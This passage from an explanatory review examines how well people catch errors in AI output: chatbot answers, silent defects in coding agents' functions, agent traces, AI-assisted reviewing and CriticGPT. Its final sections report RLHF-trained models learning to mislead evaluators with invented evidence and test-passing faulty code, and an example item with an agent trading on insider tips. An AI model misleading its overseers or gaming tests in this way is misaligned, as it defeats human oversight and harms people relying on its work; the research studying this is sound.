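A single question is also an imprecise measure of an attitude or a habit, which tends to pull correlations towards zero:

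observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If we assume it is 0.6 for both questions, the observed correlation of −0.12 would imply a true correlation of −0.20, and the lower end of the range, −0.28, would imply −0.47. A moderate tendency for trusting people to check less is therefore still possible.

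In the search experiment, people who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open ordinary web pages. But they rated their trust only after the task, as Shaw and Nave's participants did, so catching the chatbot's mistakes may have lowered their trust.

The two studies also measured different things. Pyae asked people what they usually do, and some may have claimed to check because it sounds responsible. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, but only on six trivia questions with little at stake. A better test would measure trust beforehand and then log whether people checked answers on tasks that mattered to them.

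### What logs can miss

Logs are also flawed because they can overstate how much people check. In the search experiment, pressing the search button opened a results page, which counted as a visit even if the person only glanced at it. Møller and colleagues counted a video segment as watched if more than half of it had played, whether or not the person was paying attention.

A log can also miss real checks. Participants might have used a phone or a separate browser window, and the search experiment's extension let them remove web addresses from the record.

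Checking done in one's head leaves no record in the search log. One question in the search experiment was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot wrongly answered a mosquito, and the correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and India. A careful reader could reject the mosquito without opening any page, because mosquitoes don't eat people. In the log, that reader would look the same as someone who rejected the answer on a whim.

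Asking people to think aloud while they work can disrupt the behaviour researchers want to observe. In pilot tests by Liu and colleagues, participants stopped talking when unsupervised, and supervision added to their mental effort. Studies of people reviewing code have used gaze and pauses instead, though how long someone looks at code doesn't show what they concluded.

Asking people afterwards whether they checked isn't reliable either. In the search experiment, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, but only 54 opened ordinary web pages on some questions and not others. Only 33 said they always checked, while 82 opened an ordinary web page on every question. Some of the gap may come from people who checked with other AI tools or in their heads.

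To estimate how much checking helps, researchers could give people web search on a random half of the questions, compare accuracy with and without it when the AI is wrong, and divide the gain by the share of questions on which people searched. The rough estimate for Shaw and Nave's chatbot uses the same method and rests on the same assumption.

Suppose people correctly answer 40 percent of the questions the AI got wrong when search is available and 31 percent when it isn't, and they use search on 60 percent of them. Searching then adds only 15 right answers for every 100 errors people look up (9 ÷ 0.6). A log alone would show the 60 percent checking rate but not how little the searches helped. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison on questions the AI got right, because a misleading web page can also lead people to abandon a correct answer.

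## A coding agent with hidden defects

Researchers can see from a log of web searches that someone checked an answer, but not whether the check could have exposed the mistake. With code, they can often tell, because a test either triggers a defect or doesn't. Dissanayake and colleagues used this to follow programmers from their first look at a coding agent's work until they fixed its defect or handed the work in.

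They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several described accepting work that looked finished and seemed to run, and one paid little attention to what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". The experiment therefore compared defects that visibly stop the code from working with defects that don't.

Of the 36 participants, 23 rated their Python programming skill as intermediate, 7 as advanced and 6 as beginner. Each used an agent to write six short functions, which are pieces of a program that take input and return a result. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

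Before participants could submit a function, it had to pass a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, which Dissanayake and colleagues call a silent defect. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did another of each kind in the same order. The order varied between participants.

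### Finding the defect in a billing function

One function had to calculate each member's total from a list of billing records. It was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges.

The table shows four invented tests that a participant might run on this function.

| Records for one member | Right total | Agent's total | Exposes the defect? |
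|---|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 | No |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 | No |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 | Yes |
| $50 approved, $20 refunded, $30 cancelled | $30 | $50 | Yes |

The test with a cancelled charge is sensible because it checks a rule in the brief. But the function passes, which gives the participant another reason to trust the code even though its refund rule is still untested. Rerunning the brief's example or asking the agent to check its work may also leave refunds untested.

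Both tests with a refund expose the defect, but the one with equal amounts is easier to interpret because a fully refunded member should clearly owe nothing. In the last test, a participant who hasn't worked out the $30 beforehand might find $50 plausible. Reading the few lines of code that handle refunds would also reveal the mistake.

Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect fixed it, the best result for any of the six silent defects. The worst result was one in 12, for a function that merged overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, such as one that ends at ten and another that starts at ten. Tests with classes that clearly overlap or are hours apart don't reveal this defect. Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent, but a different choice of defects would change that figure a lot.

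### Where people lost the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks. (One participant did no work on the last task, so there are 71 instead of 72.)

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
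| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after going through these stages | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last two rows differ because two people fixed a defect without running a targeted test. According to the paper's text, both did so by reading and editing the code by hand, but according to the caption to its diagram, one of the fixes came from a generic check.

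The other 43 defects got through for several reasons. In six tasks, people relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example. In five, they examined a plausible but unrelated risk, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

About two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43) happened before the participant had examined a relevant risk. Participants who did examine one usually got through the remaining stages, with about 87 percent going on from each stage to the next. Participants mainly needed help deciding what to check. Telling them to check the agent's work would have achieved little, since they already did so in all but six tasks.

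AI reviewers can also open the right file and still miss the bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarked AI agents that review code. The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2 percent, but found the actual bug in only 56.2 percent.

The counts of human participants at each stage depend partly on the researchers' judgement. One researcher classified the participants' 216 messages to the agent and the tests they wrote. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of this material and agreed with the first 75 percent of the time. The group that did only generic checking may also include a few people who read the code closely but misunderstood it, since reading leaves little trace in the record.

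### What changed after people saw their results

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round (10 of 36) to 51 percent in the second (18 of 35). They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round. The clearest change was in how often they recognised the defect once they had produced revealing evidence, which rose from 11 of 15 tasks to 19 of 20. Slightly more of their checks were relevant too, but that increase could be due to chance.

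Seeing the results may have caused the improvement, but every participant saw them, so there is no comparison group. People also had more practice with the interface and this kind of task by the second round. One participant who failed a task in the first round said afterwards that it suggested "a trap in the questions". This suspicion was correct, but it was more about the experiment than the agent. A programmer at work who learns about a bug weeks later has no such reason to expect another one in the next function.

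Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that visible failures might also make people more careful, and that a single success can be enough for them to relax again. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had failed the checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11.

The paper presents this result as suggestive, and the evidence is weak because the 11 tasks came from just six people. Even if we treat the tasks as independent, the true rate could be from almost zero to about 40 percent. The counts also don't match the paper's overall fix rate after a visible failure. The two groups together fixed 13 of 35 defects, but the reported rate of 40 percent requires 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 percent.

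Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one. But "before" refers only to the order within a round. Half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first, so this comparison can't rule out a lasting effect from that earlier failure.

### Feeling thorough, acting thoroughly and finding the defect

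Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean by good oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or inspecting code. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Suppose a participant runs the supplied billing example three times, asks the agent to look for mistakes, and then submits a function that ignores refunds. She has checked a fair amount and feels careful, but members who got refunds will still receive the wrong bill.

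On average, participants were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely changed after they saw their first results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. It was 4.08 on the class-times function, where 11 of the 12 people who had the silent defect missed it.

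Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the beginner and advanced groups were very small. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference to how many defects people fixed.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, who may use the scale differently. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing each task, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

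Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, because participants then had to correct the code and test it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. Participants also spent longer on the class-times function than on the billing function with its silent defect (8.7 minutes on average, compared with 6.1), but did far worse on it.

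### Keystrokes, eye movements and heartbeats

The researchers also recorded typing, eye movements and bodily signals to see whether these could show when someone had stopped paying attention. Typing gave the clearest result. Participants spent about 62 percent of the time not typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43 percent when they missed it. They may have used those pauses to read the code or think about unusual cases. A program that treated pauses in typing as inattention would therefore have warned many people who were paying attention.

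Smart glasses tracked participants' fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one point. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect made 147 fixations a minute, compared with 167 for people who didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute during the task where they fixed the defect. The overall gap may therefore reflect differences between people, such as programming skill, more than how closely they were looking.

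Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not clearly differ between correct and defective code, or between fixed and missed defects. They mainly showed participants settling down during the session. A participant's heart rate was far less informative than which test they ran. The experiment doesn't prove that such signals are useless, though, because averages over a whole task could hide a brief moment of alarm.

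Simple records of clicks and keystrokes have limits too. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 55 programming students whose AI tool suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as lowering a counter that should go up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also tended to accept more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). This is partly true by definition, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every error.

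Students who looked longer at a suggestion before acting tended to accept fewer planted errors, but this relation was weaker (−0.26). Students who accepted more planted errors did only slightly worse on the finished program (−0.17). A student can accept a bad line and repair it later, or reject every bad line and still write a program that doesn't work. Dissanayake and colleagues avoided part of this problem by judging the final code that participants handed in.

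### Reviewing the steps an agent took

Agents that carry out longer tasks often show a *trace*, a record of their steps and the reasons for them. A trace gives people more to check, but they may also take it as a sign that somebody has already checked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

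In the first study, people supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Six times, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three worked out the right answer.

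In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process looked reasonable. That was evidence about the plan, but a reasonable plan can still include a wrong price.

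In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace and compared this display with the standard one. Every participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and average ratings.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
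| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display. Accuracy rose only because they no longer rejected two correct answers. They caught errors about 41 seconds faster, but in such a small study even that difference could be due to chance.

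The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the standard display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to recheck. With the new display, they felt about equally sure in both cases. This comparison is based on only 11 missed errors with each display, so it needs a larger study.

The checklist may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. Like a passed check in the coding experiment, the tick seemed to show that the answer was right, even though the mistake had not been examined.

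### From one function to a day's work

The functions in the coding experiment took minutes to complete, but current agents can work on much larger jobs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

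Short tasks still resemble some real work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers often split a large job into small ones before giving them to an agent. They rarely watched the agent work and mostly reviewed the result afterwards. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some participants in the experiment did much the same, despite the warning in their instructions.

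But many small jobs add up to a lot of reviewing. Suppose an agent writes 40 functions in a day. At 10.8 minutes each, the average when participants caught a silent defect, a developer would need over seven hours. At 5.8 minutes, the average when they missed it, she would need just under four. These times include instructing the agent and correcting its code, so they are only a rough guide. In practice she would first have to choose which functions to examine closely, a stage that comes before any of those in the experiment. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

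Some defects also appear only when pieces of code work together. One function might store a $20 refund as −20, and another might subtract every refund from the bill. Each function is reasonable and could pass its own tests, but together they subtract −20, which adds $20 to the customer's bill. An experiment in which people review one function at a time can't show whether they would catch this kind of defect.

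Developers report that the volume of AI-generated code is a problem. From interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company, Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found that AI-assisted programming added to reviewers' work, partly because proposed changes became larger and more numerous. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These respondents sound warier than the participants in the experiment, but they were describing AI-written code in general, and people may distrust such code while still feeling sure about a function they have just approved.

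Reviewers at work might catch a larger or smaller share of defects than the 39 percent caught in the experiment. They might do better because they usually know their own software, colleagues may review the same code, and mistakes have consequences. One participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But participants had a complete list of requirements and only a short piece of code to review, and two-thirds of their tasks began with faulty code, which gave them more reason to be suspicious than reviewers usually have at work.

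Records of real projects don't establish how often reviewers meet such defects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared changes by agents and by people and found no sign that the agents' changes carried a greater risk of bugs. But it covered only changes that had been accepted into the software, so it excluded any defective ones that reviewers had rejected.

How people missed the defects is more likely to carry over to other settings than how often they missed them. A passing test gives direct evidence only about the cases it covers, whatever the program's size. Many experienced reviewers seem to understand this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that the effort they would put into reviewing an agent's change depended partly on whether the change was limited in scope and came with validation beyond the standard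 automatic checks.

Breaking code on purpose can show what its tests cover. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a developer who recreated particular failures and confirmed that the matching tests then failed. A reviewer could similarly take a correct billing function, delete the line that subtracts refunds, and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, none of them properly checks refunds. The reviewer wouldn't need to read the rest of the program, but she would have to think of breaking the refund code.

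Somebody also has to judge whether each test's expected result is correct, and programmers find this difficult. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and the wrong ones contained the models' own mistakes. In one example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, even though their difference is zero.

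Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but 49 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall, and poor comments made people more confident than no comment did. A developer who reviews an agent's tests instead of its code has less to read, but by these figures she would accept about half of the faulty tests.

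## Checking AI output with AI help

A reviewer who can't check everything an AI produces can ask an AI to help. The help may lead her to notice a mistake she would have missed, or to drop a correct objection. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people working alone with people who had one of two kinds of AI assistance. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, covering 3,957 items with known answers.

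Two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, answered the same items by themselves. The researchers compared their answers with the answer key and planted no errors. Many of the items resembled the work of overseeing an AI system. In one dataset, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. In another, they judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. Other items tested knowledge of facts and cultures, or had raters judge which of two replies a user had preferred.

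### Suggested answers and subtasks

In the first kind of help, Top-N assistance, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't defer to its top answer.

When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, raters who chose from the list still chose the right answer only 11 percent of the time on the deception questions and 16 percent on the reply preferences. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, since both kinds of question had only two possible answers. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or raters may have already found that answer more natural.

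In the second kind, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split each question into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, it filled in the result, which the rater could edit. Otherwise, it left the subtask for the rater. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

This was supposed to direct people's effort to the uncertain parts. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5 percent of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. The method would also present a mistake as settled if the model made the same mistake every time.

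### The committee vote

Three people judged each item in each of the three conditions, and the most common answer became the committee's answer. If three people are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right 35 percent of the time, because voting also makes a common mistake more common.

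Voting can therefore make the effect of bad advice look larger. If advice lowers each person's chance of being right from 45 to 35 percent, the committee's chance falls from about 43 to 28 percent. A committee's results therefore don't measure how often a single reviewer catches errors.

Assisted and unassisted committees also need to be the same size. Shi and colleagues first included older data in which unassisted committees averaged 7.26 answers per factual question, compared with about 3.15 for assisted ones. The larger committees voted more accurately, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance, so the researchers removed the older data.

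They also found that their software had discarded 25.8 percent of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions because people typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers from people working with subtasks. Until the researchers corrected this difference, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

### Gains and losses that nearly cancel

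Committees were right on 62.5 percent of items without help, 61.7 percent with suggested answers and 64.5 percent with subtasks. Much larger changes appear when the items are split, as in the table, into those each model got wrong by itself and those it got right. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the reported totals.

| Kind of help and items | Share of items | Right alone | Right with help | Change in points |
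|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers, Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |
| Suggested answers, Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76% | 84% | +7.3 |
| Subtasks, Gemini wrong | 36.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% | −14.4 |
| Subtasks, Gemini right | 63.4% | 78% | 89% | +11.5 |

Weighting each change by its share of the items gives the overall change:

Suggested answers: (0.347 × −16.1) + (0.653 × 7.3) = −5.6 + 4.8 = −0.8 points

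Subtasks: (0.366 × −14.4) + (0.634 × 11.5) = −5.3 + 7.3 = +2.0 points

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Committees working alone got about 500 of these right, and committees with suggested answers got about 280, some 220 fewer. On the other items, committees with suggested answers got about 190 more right than committees working alone.

If the rater's answer is final, the overall score matters, and subtasks raised it a little. But a company may already have the model's answers and employ people only to find the mistakes in them. At that task, committees with either kind of help missed about two-fifths of the corrections they would have made without it.

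A robot that carries out a dangerous household plan can do far more harm than one that needlessly refuses a safe plan. Committees correctly judged 89.7 percent of detailed but unsafe plans when they worked alone, 81.2 percent with suggested answers and 84.9 percent with subtasks. With help, they became more accurate on safe plans.

Some raters seem to have followed the advice despite having doubts. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three people who worked alone agreed. Three others, who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, all chose "deceptive", but they were less confident on average than the people who worked alone.

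### What raters actually saw

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons "observational". They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the household-robot items without help, compared with 21 who had suggested answers and 43 who had subtasks, so a few unusually careful people could have raised the unassisted score.

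The table also splits items by whether each model answered correctly on its own, not by whether the advice each rater saw was correct. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone, but not when they assisted raters. A rater may therefore have seen bad advice on an item that the table counts as "Sonnet right".

This probably happened often on the 300 factual questions, where committees' accuracy fell by 26.3 points with suggested answers. Without those questions, suggested answers would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8. The 16.1-point loss on questions Sonnet got wrong depends less on the factual questions, because Sonnet alone got only about 56 of them wrong, too few to account for more than about 4 points. But that loss doesn't measure what share of the bad advice people accepted.

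### Showing evidence without a verdict

People can correct more of an assistant's errors if it leaves the conclusion to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output, and focused on 280 sentences that the second AI was unsure about.

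People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3 percent of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did clearly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

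Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The experiment therefore shows that hiding a wrong verdict helps more clearly than it shows that people can resist misleading evidence.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, raters from the same pool had improved their accuracy without help from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. Showing them evidence no longer clearly improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

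Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work, using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. The combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. It worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well, and people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

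Shi and colleagues had less success with this approach. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was more accurate. Accuracy could have been higher, since people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items. People's mistakes also overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did, so a person working alone may be a more independent check than a second model. But the researchers had no reliable way to tell when to prefer the person.

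Seeing a model's suggested answers doesn't always make people correct fewer of its errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, but the data don't show that wrong suggestions did harm. People working alone got only 28.4 percent of these questions right, so there were few right answers that wrong suggestions could have changed.

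Help seems most useful when it makes checking easier. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked files from lawsuits in which the defendant had not responded. An assistant that cited the relevant documents made them faster and 5.3 points more accurate. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants chose which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, they were 28 points more accurate with "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options, than with conventional explanations.

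### Planted and natural errors

Natural errors make it hard to separate the effect of the AI from the difficulty of the question. Committees working alone were right on 76 percent of the items Sonnet got right but only 37 percent of those it got wrong, a gap of about 40 points. With suggested answers, the gap was 63 points. A study without an unassisted group might have attributed all 63 points to the AI.

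Researchers who plant errors can avoid this problem by choosing at random which questions get a wrong answer, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles. On average, the questions with wrong answers are then about as hard as the others.

The answer keys that researchers use to identify natural errors can also contain mistakes. Shi and colleagues required labels that were at least 90 percent accurate. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong and Sonnet gave the true answer on all of those items, about one in seven of its apparent errors would be correct answers, and raters who agreed with it would look as if it had misled them. On one item, raters seemed to have wrongly followed a model's verdict that an agent had behaved suspiciously. When the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had leaked data, as the model described.

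Shi and colleagues used errors that the models made on their own, but largely set the error rate through their choice of datasets. They chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, because a nearly perfect model would have left people little to correct.

Whoever writes the planted errors decides how hard they are to catch. In the study of online content, participants did much better when the AI's suggestion was clearly out of scope than when it was a near miss. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Those rates would probably change if the errors were subtler or more obvious.

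In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of error. They trained CriticGPT, a model that comments on faults in code written by ChatGPT. For one test set, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. For the other, they used ChatGPT's own bugs, which earlier reviewers had found and described.

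The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more serious on average. But a person had already caught every natural bug in the test set, so the set left out natural bugs that nobody had noticed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planted errors are generally harder to catch than natural ones.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist than CriticGPT did alone. In a separate test with difficult competition problems, critics did not clearly help people choose the correct program.

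Because CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between inserted and natural errors a key limitation.

They also looked for errors that people had missed, by running the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. In 24 percent of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged. But the results show that human reviewers had missed some serious, naturally occurring errors.

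### Errors that survive training for approval

Missed errors matter more when developers train a model on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. An answer can still get a high rating if raters miss a mistake they would have marked down.

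Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and people catch 80 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. They catch 50 in all, 40 obvious and 10 subtle. If training then removes that many errors of each kind, 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain, and people catch 8 of each. Their overall catch rate has fallen from 50 to 32 percent, although they are as careful as before.

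The model in this example has improved, since people now miss 34 errors instead of 50. But a researcher who planted equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors would still measure a 50 percent catch rate and so overestimate how well people catch the errors that remain.

Training might also make a model better at defending its wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing models before and after training. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and gave 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

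| Task and what training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, predicted ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from easier questions dropping out. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's answers, and the models became hardly any more accurate.

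After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs from before training typically failed the first test. Training had rewarded code for passing simple tests, and the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got past the automatic checks by passing such tests.

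Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting flawed programs from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. Although this result concerns an automated method rather than human reviewers, it is another reason not to assume that deliberately created errors resemble a model's own.

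In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how realistic the training was. They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted ratings was not given the story. Training could therefore reward arguments for being persuasive but had little way to reward them for being true.

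They reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer received higher predicted ratings while becoming less accurate. That pattern also didn't appear when they cut the text again but kept the newer model, so the missing text alone can't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

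Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that cutting long text is common in training, and that hiding the story imitates human raters who have no time to read it. The second argument is reasonable for some rating work, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should answer questions about a story it mostly hasn't seen.

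The human results still show that these particular models' wrong answers became harder to reject, but the critique makes them much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result may be more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The behavior rewarded in a model's training probably affects how convincing its remaining errors are. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

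To compare planted and natural errors fairly, researchers could mix both kinds in one task and give it to the same reviewers. The researchers would need an answer key or thorough tests to find the natural errors, including those no reviewer noticed. Repeating the comparison with models trained in different ways would show whether training for approval widens the gap between how often reviewers catch each kind.

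## Planted faults in training and daily work

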